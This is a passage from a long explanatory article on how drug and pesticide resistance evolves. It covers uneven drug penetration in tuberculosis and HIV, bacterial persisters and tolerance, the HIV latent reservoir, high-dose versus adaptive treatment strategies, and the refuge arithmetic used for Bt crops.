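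The same review describes a study by Keertan Dheda and colleagues of patients with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis whose second-line treatment had failed. The study found hidden monotherapy in only a minority of lesions. Resistance was higher where several drugs were present but all at low concentrations. In these patients, low concentrations overall may have contributed more to resistance than the drugs' failure to reach the same places. The patients' bacteria already resisted the main first-line drugs, so the finding may not apply to how ordinary tuberculosis first becomes resistant.

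### Does HIV still replicate during treatment?

The spatial models assume that the pathogen keeps replicating somewhere in the body. Researchers disagree about whether HIV does this in people whose treatment keeps the virus in their blood below the level standard tests can detect. The virus returns in almost everyone who stops treatment, but it can return from the latent reservoir without having replicated during treatment.

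In *A roadmap to a cure*, Stevenson (2012) argued that HIV continues to replicate in lymphoid tissue during treatment, while acknowledging that this was the less popular view. Some of the evidence comes from adding raltegravir, which stops HIV from inserting its DNA into a cell's own, to patients' existing drugs. Viral DNA that can't be inserted sometimes closes into a circle. If the existing drugs already prevented all new infections, adding raltegravir should not produce more circles. But Jagarapu and colleagues describe a trial in which about 29 percent of patients had a temporary increase. According to a mathematical analysis, a rapid rise followed by a fall is evidence of substantial ongoing infection.

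Genetic evidence seemed to support this in 2016, when Ramon Lorenzo-Redondo and colleagues compared viruses from the blood and lymph nodes after three and six months of treatment. The sequences differed. *Controversies in the Design of Strategies for the Cure of HIV Infection* reports that the team proposed HIV was replicating in lymphoid tissue, with little exchange between that tissue and the blood. Critics objected that treatment had been too short and questioned the method used to reconstruct the virus's evolution.

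Another study, *CD8 lymphocytes mitigate HIV-1 persistence in lymph node follicular helper T cells*, found HIV RNA or protein in the lymph nodes of 12 of 14 people who had started treatment very soon after infection. This shows that the virus persists there, but not that it is still spreading, because an infected cell can make viral RNA and protein without infecting another cell.

If HIV kept replicating during treatment, it should accumulate new mutations, but *Impact of Antiretroviral Therapy Duration on HIV-1 Infection of T Cells* notes that studies of people on long-term treatment have generally not found them. When infected cells divide, they copy the viral DNA along with their own, which helps the virus persist without new infections.

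In *No evidence for ongoing replication on ART in SIV-infected macaques*, Immonen, Fennessey and colleagues (2024) looked for new mutations under more controlled conditions. They infected 21 macaques with a genetically tagged strain of SIV, a relative of HIV, and began treatment 10 or 27 days later, before the virus had diversified much. Treatment lasted 285 to 1,200 days. They compared 1,352 nearly complete viral sequences from blood, lymph nodes and spleen, and concluded that the virus had not evolved during treatment in any animal. The same tests readily detected evolution in two untreated macaques over about two weeks.

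Immonen and colleagues then stopped treatment in four animals to check whether the virus had been replicating in tissue they hadn't sampled. None of the 336 sequences from the returning virus showed signs of further evolution, though they still can't exclude replication somewhere unsampled. Early treatment made new mutations easier to detect, but it may also have prevented the lasting inflammation that enlarges lymph nodes. In the model by Jagarapu and colleagues, replication was most likely when lymph nodes were inflamed and enlarged.

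The rarity of resistance is another argument against a large sanctuary site. After treatment begins, HIV in the blood falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Sanche, Mesplède and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring an alternative explanation for the second phase of viral decay*, tested whether replication in a poorly treated zone could cause the slower decline. Their model could match this decline only if efavirenz levels in the zone were at least 88 times lower than in the blood, whereas levels in lymph nodes are about 17 times lower. The model also predicted that drug resistance would be frequent, but doctors do not see frequent resistance.

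Most of the evidence therefore suggests that effective treatment stops nearly all HIV replication in most patients. In the minority who develop resistance, the virus could still have taken the stepwise route, especially since a very small one-drug zone could be enough. Virus emerging from the latent reservoir could also enter such a zone already carrying a resistance mutation from before treatment.

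### Drugs that reach the same places

Moreno-Gamez and colleagues modeled what happens when a doctor replaces one of two drugs with another that spreads more widely. The two-drug zone stays the same size, but some of the drug-free zone becomes a one-drug zone. The total infection gets smaller, but resistance at first evolves much faster as the one-drug zone grows. It evolves fastest when the drug-free and one-drug zones are about equal in size. Beyond that point, resistance slows again because the shrinking drug-free zone produces fewer mutants. If the drug-free zone disappears, a cure becomes possible.

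A pair of drugs that reach the same places can therefore prevent resistance better than a pair that covers more of the body and suppresses more of the infection. The best choice is still a pair that leaves no drug-free zone. If that isn't possible, in the model it is better to avoid places that only one drug reaches, even if a small part of the infection then receives no drug. Removing one of these single-drug places may help little if another remains.

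The model supports this advice only where the untreated part of the infection is harmless in itself. A patient with an untreated tuberculosis lesion could become seriously ill long before a doubly resistant strain appeared. Doctors have treated some staphylococcal infections with vancomycin, which penetrates tissue poorly, and rifampicin, which penetrates it well, to cover more of the body. Moreno-Gamez and colleagues suggest that such pairs may often fail because bacteria become resistant to rifampicin where it acts alone.

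In that case, replacing rifampicin would not solve the problem. Pleuni Pennings, who worked on both this model and the later HIV study, gives a similar example in Infection Control Today's *Imperfect drug penetration speeds pathogens resistance study finds*. If drug B reaches the brain and drug A doesn't, the pathogen becomes resistant to drug B, but it may be drug A that needs improving. The comparison of lopinavir with nelfinavir is consistent with this, since a better partner drug reduced resistance in patients who were still taking lamivudine. But the comparison did not isolate the effect of penetration, and the Microbiology Society's *Could combining drugs with different targets increase resistance?* lists a clinical test of matched drugs as future work.

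## Dormant cells that outlast treatment

A drug can reach a cell at full strength and still fail to kill it, because many drugs work only on growing cells. In 1944 Joseph Bigger found that penicillin left a few staphylococci alive in his cultures, and that these grew normally once the penicillin was gone. He believed they had survived by being dormant, and he named them persisters. *Eradication of Drug-Tolerant Mycobacterium tuberculosis 2022* recounts that he also insisted that persisters were not resistant.

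### Resistance, tolerance and persistence

Researchers later used these words loosely, so a 2018 workshop tried to settle their meanings. Balaban, Helaine and colleagues published the result in *Definitions and guidelines for research on antibiotic persistence* (2019). A resistant bacterium can multiply despite the drug, and stopping it takes a higher concentration. A tolerant population can't multiply under the drug, but it dies more slowly, so killing 99 percent of it takes longer. Persistence is tolerance in only a small part of a population, generally less than 0.1 percent according to *Recent advances in the understanding, detection and therapeutic targeting of bacterial recalcitrance*.

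Once the dose is well above what stops growth, raising it further makes little difference to the number of persisters. The descendants of persisters are as susceptible as the original population. But a heritable mutation can increase the share of cells that become persisters. In the *hipA7* strain of *E. coli*, for example, about 1 percent of cells become persisters.

A killing curve makes persisters visible. Researchers add an antibiotic to a culture, take samples at intervals and count the bacteria that can still form colonies. If a fraction *α* of the cells are persisters, the share of all cells alive after time *t* is

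(1 − *α*) × e^(−*k*₁*t*) + *α* × e^(−*k*₂*t*),

where *k*₁ is the death rate of ordinary cells and *k*₂ the much lower death rate of persisters. In the invented example below, a billion bacteria include 100,000 persisters. Ordinary cells fall tenfold every hour and persisters tenfold every ten hours.

| Hours of treatment | Ordinary cells | Persisters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
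| 2 | 10,000,000 | 63,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 8 | 10 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, the total number of living cells falls steeply for about four hours and then follows a much flatter line. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in persisters* explains that extending the flatter line back to the start gives the original number of persisters. The ordinary cells are gone after about nine hours, but the persisters last about 50.

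A few resistant mutants can produce a similar bend. To tell them apart from persisters, *Need for standardization in sub-lethal antibiotics research* recommends regrowing the survivors and treating them again. The drug kills the descendants of resistant survivors much less well, while the descendants of persisters die along the same curve as before.

### Why adding drugs may not help

Many antibiotics kill by making a process inside the cell damage it, rather than just stopping the process. Penicillin makes a growing bacterium damage its own wall, and fluoroquinolones make an enzyme that handles DNA leave breaks in the DNA. In a dormant cell these processes have slowed or stopped, so neither kind of drug can do much damage.

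Suppose that each of two drugs leaves one cell in 10,000 alive. If the survivors of one drug were no more likely than other cells to survive the other, only ten of a billion bacteria would survive both. But if the same dormant cells survive each drug, 100,000 survive both, and adding a third drug of the same kind would still leave 100,000. These cells have not mutated, and resistance to one drug may be independent of resistance to the others. They survive all the drugs because each drug depends on cell growth to work.

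Tolerance to one antibiotic only partly overlaps with tolerance to others. *Antibiotic tolerance and persistence in clinical isolates of Escherichia coli* found that the share of persisters differed between classes of antibiotic, and that tolerance may be specific to the way a drug acts. Some cells are also tolerant without being dormant. The remedy is to include a drug that attacks something a dormant cell still needs.

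### Why tuberculosis treatment takes months

Isoniazid kills roughly 95 percent of the tuberculosis bacteria in a patient's sputum within two days, but then the killing slows sharply. Standard treatment lasts six months because patients who stop early often relapse, usually with bacteria that are still susceptible to the drugs.

A trial in East Africa in the early 1970s showed which drugs reduce relapse after treatment. All the patients in the six-month groups took streptomycin and isoniazid, and some also took a third drug. About 29 percent of those on the two drugs alone relapsed. Adding thiacetazone, which mainly stops bacteria from growing, reduced this only to about 22 percent, while adding pyrazinamide reduced it to about 8 percent and rifampicin to about 3 percent. In Mitchison's hypothesis, pyrazinamide and rifampicin kill bacteria that isoniazid largely misses.

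Clearing bacteria from the sputum faster isn't enough to shorten treatment. In the REMoxTB trial, published in 2014, doctors replaced either isoniazid or ethambutol with moxifloxacin and stopped treatment after four months. Patients' sputum cleared sooner, but only 80 percent had a good outcome when moxifloxacin replaced isoniazid and 85 percent when it replaced ethambutol, compared with 92 percent on the standard six-month treatment. In 2021, a four-month combination that included moxifloxacin and a high daily dose of rifapentine, a longer-lasting relative of rifampicin, matched the standard treatment.

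Bedaquiline, now one of the main drugs for resistant tuberculosis, blocks the enzyme that makes most of the bacterium's energy supply. Dormant bacteria need less energy but still need some, so the drug kills them too. Treatment probably also takes longer because drugs reach damaged lung tissue unevenly, and the trials don't show how much of the extra time is due to dormancy.

### The latent reservoir of HIV

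HIV inserts its DNA into the DNA of the cell it infects. Some infected immune cells then return to a resting state, in which they lack the active proteins needed to read the viral genes. The viral genes produce nothing, so the immune system doesn't detect the cell. HIV drugs don't affect the cell either, because each drug blocks a step in making or spreading new virus.

In 1995 Tae-Wook Chun and colleagues found HIV DNA inserted into the genomes of resting T cells. In *Identification of a reservoir for HIV-1 in patients* (1997), Finzi, Hermankova and colleagues examined 22 people who had been successfully treated with combination therapy for up to 30 months. They routinely recovered virus that could still replicate, from between 0.2 and 16.4 of every million resting T cells. People treated for longer didn't have fewer of these cells. According to *Why the HIV Reservoir Never Runs Dry*, the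 recovered viruses generally had no resistance mutations to the drugs the patients were taking, and had escaped the drugs by being inactive.

Finzi, Blankson and colleagues (1999), in *Latent infection of CD4+ T cells provides a mechanism for lifelong persistence*, measured the reservoir's decline in 34 adults and found a half-life of 43.9 months. At that rate, a reservoir of only 100,000 cells would take about 17 halvings, or some 60 years, to empty. Siliciano, Kajdas and colleagues (2003), in *Long-term follow-up studies confirm the stability of the latent reservoir for HIV-1*, found almost the same half-life in people treated for up to seven years.

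Even 60 years now looks optimistic. In *The latent reservoir of inducible, infectious HIV-1 does not decrease*, McMyn, Varriale and colleagues (2023) studied 42 people who had kept the virus suppressed for 22 years on average. If the early decline had continued, about 0.02 resting T cells per million would have yielded virus. The actual figure was 0.62, slightly higher than in people treated for less than seven years. The best estimate was that the reservoir doubled every 23 years after the seventh year of treatment, though the data also fit no change. A test that counts intact viral DNA, without checking whether it can produce virus, did show a decline, with a half-life of nine years.

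The reservoir lasts because infected cells keep dividing. In the study by McMyn and colleagues, about 80 percent of the recovered viruses had an envelope gene identical to that of another virus from the same blood sample.

Cells in the reservoir occasionally become active and make virus. During treatment, the drugs keep that virus from spreading to new cells. If treatment stops, the virus usually returns within weeks, so treatment has to continue for life.

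### Attempts at a cure

In July 2026 a systematic review, *Broadly neutralizing antibodies for HIV therapy in clinical trials*, still found no practical way to cure HIV. Doctors have eliminated the virus only in patients who received stem-cell transplants for life-threatening blood cancers, according to *Deliberative dialogues in rural South Africa reveal public support and communication challenges*. The procedure is too dangerous and expensive for people who are doing well on pills.

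One alternative, "shock and kill", uses drugs to reactivate the virus so that the immune system can find and destroy the infected cells. *Beyond Antiretroviral Therapy*, published in April 2026, reports that drugs aimed at latency have not consistently reduced the reservoir in human trials. Gene editing can cut viral DNA out of cells or disable it, but getting the editing tools safely into enough cells remains difficult.

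Antibodies that recognize many strains of HIV have done better at delaying the virus's return. *Searching for a HIV-1 Cure* reports that in the TITAN trial, 36 percent of participants who received two such antibodies kept partial or complete control of the virus for 25 weeks without their usual drugs. The same review describes an experiment in macaques in which antibodies and an immune stimulant produced lasting control in about 70 percent of the animals. That is encouraging for long-term remission, but the reservoir shrank only modestly, so the treatment did not eliminate the virus.

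### Does a cell that never restarts matter?

A dormant cell that never becomes active again can't cause a relapse. Balaban and colleagues define a cell as tolerant only if it can regrow after the antibiotic is gone. So the number of dormant cells can be a misleading measure of the risk of relapse.

Fewer than 10 percent of the HIV DNA copies that McMyn's team detected were intact, and most of the rest could never produce working virus. Even among the intact copies, only about one in 50 produced virus when the researchers activated the cells once. The other 49 may still produce virus after a later activation, and laboratories have no test that can show a cell will never restart.

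In people treated for about 20 years, the surviving intact copies of the virus tend to lie in stretches of DNA that the cell rarely reads. Yet McMyn's team found no significant difference between people treated for about 22 years and people treated for about six in the share of intact viruses the team could activate. This result counts against some researchers' hope that decades of treatment would leave only viruses that can't wake.

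*Latent HIV Reservoirs in the Central Nervous System* describes another approach, "block and lock", which aims to silence the viral DNA permanently. People who control HIV without drugs offer some support for the idea, because their intact viral DNA also lies mostly in regions of the genome that are rarely read. If the approach worked, a patient could stop treatment with the reservoir still in place. It would have to stop the viral DNA from producing proteins as well as new virus, because some defective copies of HIV that can't replicate still make proteins that may contribute to inflammation.

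### Tolerance can come before resistance

Dormant cells that start growing again may also make resistance more likely. Yong (2014) describes an experiment in which Ofer Fridman repeatedly exposed *E. coli* to high doses of ampicillin and regrew the survivors. About one cell in 1,000 survived at first, and about one in ten after ten cycles. The bacteria had acquired mutations that lengthened their lag, the pause before they start growing in fresh medium. They were no better at growing in ampicillin, but more of them stayed dormant while it was present.

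Levin-Reisman, Ronin and colleagues (2017) treated 14 cultures from three *E. coli* strains with ampicillin every day and let them regrow between treatments (*Antibiotic tolerance facilitates the evolution of resistance*). Delayed growth appeared after three or four cycles, but the concentration of ampicillin needed to stop the bacteria from growing rose only after 7 to 17. In 11 cultures, it eventually reached at least seven times its original level.

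Sequencing showed that the first resistant clone in each population also carried a mutation in a gene linked to tolerance, and that this mutation had been present before the resistance mutation. This ruled out the possibility that tolerant and resistant bacteria were separate lineages that happened to appear in that order. When the team reversed the tolerance mutations, the long lag disappeared but the resistance remained. Cultures that started out tolerant also became resistant sooner than ordinary ones.

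Tolerance mutations came first partly because changes in many genes can lengthen the lag, while strong ampicillin resistance came mostly from changes in one small stretch of DNA. The first resistance mutation was also too weak to protect a cell fully at the dose used. In an invented example, such a mutant has 1,000 descendants when the next dose arrives, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of surviving. The chance that any survives is about 1 percent. If tolerance raises each cell's chance to one in 1,000, the chance that any survives rises to 63 percent. Levin-Reisman and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their measurements and calculated that resistance would have taken more than 100 cycles to become established without tolerance.

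The effect was strongest at doses too high for any single resistance mutation to overcome. At lower doses, fully resistant mutants could take over even without tolerance.

### When one drug no longer protects the other

Jiafeng Liu, Nathalie Balaban and colleagues then looked for the same sequence in patients receiving drug combinations. CIDRAP's *Antibiotic tolerance can affect combo treatments, study finds* (2020) describes their study of two patients in Jerusalem. Both had blood infections with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) that had lasted two weeks despite treatment. One patient first received vancomycin, and tolerant bacteria appeared within four days. Doctors added rifampicin, and on day eight they replaced vancomycin with daptomycin.

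The bacteria that had become tolerant to vancomycin also died more slowly under daptomycin, which should have killed any that became resistant to rifampicin. In the laboratory, these bacteria quickly became resistant when the researchers added rifampicin, while bacteria from the patient's first day did not. In a tolerant population, a rifampicin-resistant mutant can live long enough to multiply when drug levels fall between doses. The team saw similar effects in *E. coli* with some, but not all, combinations of other antibiotics.

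Two patients can show that this happens but not how often. In Scientific American's *Bacteria “Tolerant” of One Antibiotic Are More Likely to Develop Resistance*, Ramanan Laxminarayan, who was not involved in the study, said that doctors would have to rethink their entire approach to antibiotics. Andrew Berti and Elizabeth Hirsch, who wrote a commentary on the study, still saw a clear role for combinations against staphylococci that are not tolerant, but hospital laboratories have no routine test for tolerance.

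Other evidence from patients is mixed. *Long-term evolution of antibiotic tolerance in Pseudomonas aeruginosa lung infections* tracked bacteria from people with cystic fibrosis for up to 40 years. Tolerance sometimes helped resistance evolve, but not always, and it was hard to predict when it would. In the study of clinical *E. coli*, none of the isolates showed increased tolerance and only one had an unusually high share of persisters.

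### Drug-tolerant cancer cells

Cancer cells can survive treatment in a similar way. In 2010 Sreenath Sharma and colleagues exposed lung cancer cells to an EGFR-blocking drug at a dose far above the one that normally kills them. About 0.3 percent survived, mostly without dividing, and their descendants became susceptible again after a period without the drug. Papaneophytou links a related group, cancer stem-like cells, to the return of tumors after treatment.

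Drug-tolerant cancer cells can also acquire resistance mutations. In 2016 Aaron Hata and colleagues showed that some lung cancer cells with no detectable resistance mutation survived an EGFR drug and then acquired one during treatment. A newer drug designed to work despite that mutation killed these cells less readily than cells that had carried the mutation from the start.

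## What a high dose does and when it backfires

Raising the dose of an antibiotic does little to persisters, but high doses of antibiotics and insecticides can kill cells and insects that are only partly resistant. Doctors and crop scientists both recommend high doses, for different reasons. A doctor gives a high dose to shrink an infection so fast that few new mutants arise. In a Bt crop, which makes insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a high dose is one that kills insects carrying a single copy of a resistance gene. This definition has no direct counterpart in bacteria, because they usually have one copy of each gene, while insects have two, one from each parent.

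### The same gene at different doses

An insect can carry zero, one or two copies of a resistance gene. Dominance, written *h*, measures how far one copy protects its carrier:

*h* = (*W*₁ − *W*₀) / (*W*₂ − *W*₀),

where *W*₀, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the shares of insects with zero, one and two copies that survive. If one copy protects as well as two, *h* is 1 and the resistance is dominant. If one copy gives no protection, *h* is 0 and the resistance is recessive.

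*h* depends on the dose because survival does. In the invented example below, the dose that kills half of the insects, *d*₅₀, is 1 for those with no resistance copy, 10 for those with one and 1,000 for those with two. In all three groups, the share that survives a dose *d* is 1/(1 + (*d*/*d*₅₀)³).

| Dose | No copies: survive | One copy: survive | Two copies: survive | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
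| 1 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 89% | 100% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.006% | 6% | 100% | 0.06 |
| 116 | Almost none | 0.06% | 99.8% | 0.0006 |

The same gene is almost fully dominant at a dose of 1 and almost fully recessive at 116. A dose of 5 spares most insects with one copy of the gene, even though it looks excellent to a farmer because it kills more than 99 percent of ordinary insects.

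Insects with one copy of the resistance gene matter because a rare gene is nearly always present in single copies. If one gene copy in 1,000 is the resistant version and insects mate at random, about one insect in 500 carries one copy and only one in a million carries two. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Background for Insect Resistance Management Questions* (2000) includes a model by the entomologist Fred Gould that starts from this frequency, with a fifth of the crop planted as a refuge. If one in 1,000 single-copy insects survived on the Bt crop, the resistance gene took about 62 years to reach a frequency of one half. If one in 100 survived, it took about 23 years. In a case meant to resemble the cotton bollworm, where one in five single-copy insects and one in ten fully susceptible insects survived, it took less than eight years.

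Even a very high dose spares insects with two copies, which is why growers also plant refuges.

### The official definition for Bt crops

The FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel, a group of outside scientists advising the EPA on pesticides, defined a high dose as "25 times the toxin concentration needed to kill susceptible larvae" in *Bacillus thuringiensis (Bt) Plant-Pesticides and Resistance Management* (1998). The definition does not specify what share of the larvae has to die. The EPA adopted the 25-fold standard and repeated the definition almost word for word, again without a percentage, in its *Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants Biopesticides Registration Action Document* (2001).

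*Bt Plant-Pesticides Risk and Benefit Assessments* (2001), by the FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel, later defined the baseline as the dose that kills 99 percent of a susceptible population. The choice of baseline greatly affects how many single-copy insects survive. In the example above, the dose that kills half of susceptible insects is 1, and 6 percent of single-copy insects survive 25 times that dose. The dose that kills 99 percent of susceptible insects is about 4.6, and 25 times that is 116, which only 0.06 percent of single-copy insects survive.

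Other sources define a high dose by the share of insects it kills. Sappington (2024), in *Critical Facets of European Corn Borer Adult Movement Ecology*, calls a crop high dose if it kills all or almost all insects with one copy of a resistance gene. DTN's *Bt Battle Strategy* (2018), a farm-press article, says a high dose kills 99.99 percent of exposed insects. The 1998 panel used the same figure in one of the five tests it proposed for whether a crop met its definition. Researchers would survey large numbers of plants in the field to confirm that the crop killed at least 99.99 percent of the pest, which would probably mean that it also killed 95 percent of insects with one copy of the gene. The EPA's papers of 2000 and 2001 give 99.9 percent for the same test.

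The panel called all five tests imperfect and required a crop to pass two. One test uses older larvae as stand-ins for partly resistant insects. If researchers can find a larval stage that tolerates about 25 times as much toxin as newly hatched larvae do, they put larvae of that stage on the crop and check whether at least 95 percent die.

Michael Caprio, an entomologist at Mississippi State University, proposed raising the standard from 25 to 50. He had collected measurements of how much more toxin single-copy insects could tolerate than susceptible ones, and the difference was more than 25-fold in four of 17 cases and more than 50-fold in one. Critics replied that single-copy insects tested so far did not survive on the high-dose crops then in use, and that more toxin might harm other species. Most of the panel saw too little reason to change the standard, but the panel also said that nobody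 could rigorously defend any single number, because nobody could predict the properties of every resistance gene in the field. Even susceptible populations varied in their tolerance, by up to 8-fold in the tobacco budworm and 16-fold in the cotton bollworm, so the result of a test depended on which insects the researchers chose.

Bt potatoes killed Colorado potato beetle larvae with at least 157-fold resistance, and Bt corn killed European corn borers with more than 60-fold resistance. But none of the Bt cotton varieties then on sale provided a high dose against the cotton bollworm, and according to EPA's *White Paper on Resistance in Lepidopteran Pests* (2018), no Bt toxin does.

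### The medical case for hitting hard

The medical argument for high doses is older than antibiotics. The German physician Paul Ehrlich, whose laboratory developed the first effective drug for syphilis, had seen the parasites that cause sleeping sickness become resistant to drugs in mice. In a lecture in London in 1913, he advised doctors to hit microbes hard and early. Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, gave similar advice in his 1945 Nobel lecture. He imagined a man who takes too little penicillin for a sore throat, breeds resistant streptococci and fatally infects his wife. (The streptococcus that typically causes sore throats has in fact remained susceptible to penicillin.)

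A high dose leaves fewer cells to mutate, and it can also kill mutants whose resistance is weak. In the 1990s Karl Drlica, Xilin Zhao and their colleagues studied this second effect by spreading very large numbers of bacteria on plates containing different concentrations of fluoroquinolones. As the concentration rose, the number of colonies fell sharply when the drug began to stop ordinary bacteria. The number then stayed roughly level because mutants were still growing, until the drug stopped them too and it fell sharply again.

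The range of drug concentrations between the two falls is the mutant selection window. Its lower limit is the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), which is just enough to stop susceptible bacteria from growing. Its upper limit is the mutant prevention concentration, at which no colony grows from about 10 billion cells. That many cells will include some with one resistance mutation but almost never any with two.

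The table shows such a window. The dose-response function and the assumption that a mutant tolerates 28 times as much drug come from the model by Nyhoegen and colleagues, but the growth rates are invented. Without the drug, susceptible cells grow at a rate of 1 per hour and mutants at 0.9. Negative numbers mean the population is shrinking.

| Concentration (multiples of the MIC) | Growth rate of susceptible cells | Growth rate of mutants |
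|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | −4.0 | 0.87 |
| 28 | −5.0 | 0 |
| 56 | −5.0 | −1.6 |

At drug concentrations between 1 and 28 times the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), susceptible bacteria die while resistant mutants grow. A dose above this range stops both. Bt crops have a similar dangerous range, in which the toxin kills ordinary insects but not those with one copy of a resistance gene.

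Selection for resistance also occurs below the window, whose lower limit is only the point where susceptible cells stop growing. In this example, mutants outgrow susceptible cells at any concentration above about 0.3 times the MIC, although both still grow below the MIC. In 2011, Erik Gullberg and colleagues found in competition experiments that some antibiotics favored resistant bacteria at concentrations up to several hundred times below the MIC.

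Keeping drug levels above the window is often impossible. They fall through it between doses, and some mutations protect a cell against more drug than a patient can tolerate. For rifampicin and isoniazid, stopping resistant tuberculosis bacteria takes higher concentrations than the usual doses produce in the blood. A second drug can stop those mutants at a dose the patient can tolerate.

### When killing competitors helps resistance

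In *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy* (2011), Andrew Read, Troy Day and Silvie Huijben argued that the usual advice to treat aggressively concentrates on preventing new mutants and neglects resistant cells that are already present. Susceptible cells compete with these resistant cells and can provoke immune responses that harm both. A drug that kills the susceptible cells quickly also removes this restraint, an effect called competitive release. If the resistant cells can survive the highest dose a patient can tolerate, aggressive treatment helps them more than mild treatment does.

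Huijben, Read and colleagues tested this in mice with malaria. In *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* (2013), they reported that less aggressive treatment reduced the probability of passing on resistant parasites by more than 150-fold, and the mice did no worse. But these mice carried resistant parasites from the start, which is when competitive release matters most, so the experiment is weaker evidence about infections in which resistance has yet to arise.

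In Day and Read's 2016 model, which includes both the number of resistant mutants and the competition they face, the risk of resistance typically rises with the dose, peaks and then falls. Suppose that at the lowest dose that still treats the disease, 1,000 mutants arise, but competition leaves each with only a one in 100,000 chance of taking over. The risk is then about 1 percent. At a middle dose only 100 arise, but each has a one in 1,000 chance because it has fewer competitors, so the risk is about 10 percent. At the highest tolerable dose just 10 arise, and each has a one in 2,000 chance because the drug also slows its growth, so the risk falls to 0.5 percent.

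In this invented case, the highest dose is best and the middle one is worst. But if the mutants were fully resistant, the highest dose would not slow them, and each might have a one in 100 chance of taking over. The risk would again be about 10 percent, and the lowest dose would be best. When the risk has a single peak, the best dose is always at one end of the usable range, but which end can depend on small differences in the drug or the pathogen. Researchers could in principle find the best dose by comparing just the lowest and highest acceptable doses.

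Roger Kouyos and colleagues reviewed the dispute in *The Path of Least Resistance* (2014) and concluded that neither aggressive nor moderate treatment is best in general. A moderate dose that spares susceptible bacteria may leave the patient ill and infectious for longer.

### Adaptive therapy for cancer

Sparing susceptible cells makes the most sense when a cure is unlikely and resistant cells are already present, as in many advanced cancers. In adaptive therapy, doctors adjust or pause a drug depending on how the tumor responds, so that enough susceptible cells survive to compete with resistant ones.

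The possible benefit is large if this competition is strong. Suppose a tumor's cells double every month when they have plenty of room, and their growth slows in proportion as the tumor approaches its maximum size. Resistant cells start at 0.1 percent of that maximum, and the cancer is out of control when they reach 80 percent. If a drug immediately kills all the susceptible cells, the resistant cells reach that point in about 12 months. If doctors instead hold the whole tumor at 80 percent of its maximum, the resistant cells grow at a fifth of their full speed and take about 48 months. Holding the tumor at 20 percent gains less than two months over killing all the susceptible cells, because cells in a small tumor compete very little. So the method works best when the patient can safely live with a fairly large tumor.

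This example doesn't assume that resistance slows growth, though that would help, and it ignores new mutations. Unlike a refuge for insects, the method doesn't involve mating.

The best-known trial of adaptive therapy treated advanced prostate cancer with abiraterone, a drug that blocks production of the male hormones these tumors use to grow. At the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, Jingsong Zhang, Robert Gatenby and colleagues stopped the drug when a patient's PSA, a blood marker of the tumor, fell below half its original level, and restarted it when PSA returned to the original level. In results published in 2022, the cancer typically stayed under control for 33.5 months in the 17 patients on adaptive therapy and 14.3 months in the 16 on continuous treatment. Median survival was 58.5 months in the adaptive group and 31.3 months in the continuous group. The adaptive group spent 46 percent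 of the time off the drug, and four of its patients were still going on and off it after 53 to 70 months.

The trial did not assign patients at random. The comparison group met the entry requirements but had chosen standard dosing, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Researchers designed randomized trials, including ANZadapt for prostate cancer and ACTOv for ovarian cancer, to make a fairer comparison.

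S1320, a randomized melanoma trial published in 2020, tested scheduled pauses in treatment. In the trial, 206 patients whose cancer had not worsened during eight weeks of dabrafenib and trametinib either continued both drugs or alternated three weeks off with five weeks on. The cancer typically stayed under control for another 9 months with continuous treatment and another 5.5 months with pauses, while median survival was 29.2 months in both groups. The pauses were set by the calendar, not by tumor size, so S1320 did not test adaptive therapy. It did show that giving susceptible melanoma cells time to recover was not enough on its own to delay resistance.

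## Why refuges need mating and recessive resistance

Insects with two copies of a resistance gene survive even a high dose, so growers of Bt crops rely on a refuge to deal with them. If these insects mate with susceptible ones from the refuge, their offspring carry only one copy, and the crop can kill them.

Suppose that one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant and that five million larvae hatch, a fifth of them in the refuge. About five larvae carry two resistant copies and about 10,000 carry one. On the Bt crop, only four larvae survive, all with two resistant copies. The refuge produces a million adults, about 2,000 of which carry one resistant copy. If all the adults mate at random, each of the four crop survivors has a 99.8 percent chance of mating with an insect that carries no resistant copy. Without a refuge, only the five larvae with two resistant copies would survive, and if they mated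 with each other, all their offspring would be fully resistant.

### The arithmetic for one gene

Let *q* be the share of gene copies that are resistant and *f* the share of larvae that hatch in the refuge. Assume that every larva in the refuge survives. On the crop, all larvae with two resistance copies survive, none without a copy do, and a share *h* of those with one copy do. Resistance has no cost. The fitness of each kind of insect, here its average chance of survival across crop and refuge, is then:

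- no resistance copy: *f*
- one copy: *w* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*h*
- two copies: 1

A resistance copy is paired with another resistance copy with probability *q* and with a susceptible one with probability 1 − *q*, so its average fitness is *q* + (1 − *q*)*w*. Dividing by the average fitness of all insects gives the frequency in the next generation:

*q*′ = *q* × [*q* + (1 − *q*)*w*] / [(1 − *q*)²*f* + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*w* + *q*²].

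If resistance is fully recessive (*h* = 0) and the refuge share *f* is 0.2, this simplifies to *q*′ = *q*(1 + 4*q*)/(1 + 4*q*²). In one generation, a frequency of 0.001 rises to 0.001004, an increase of 0.4 percent. For half of the gene copies to be resistant, 1/*q* has to fall from 1,000 to 2. It falls by almost (1 − *f*)/*f* = 4 per generation, so this should take roughly 250 generations. Repeating the exact formula gives 258. The frequency takes 228 generations to reach 1 percent and only 30 more to reach one half.

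The result depends heavily on *h*:

| Dominance (*h*) | Fitness with one copy | Rise in gene frequency in the first generation | Generation in which it passes one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4% | 258 |
| 0.01 | 0.208 | 4.4% | 66 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 40% | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 396% | 6 |

Even a small *h* has a large effect. In the example, about 8,000 single-copy larvae hatch on the crop. If 1 percent of them survive, those 80 insects carry ten times as many resistance copies as the four survivors with two copies each.

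### The early models

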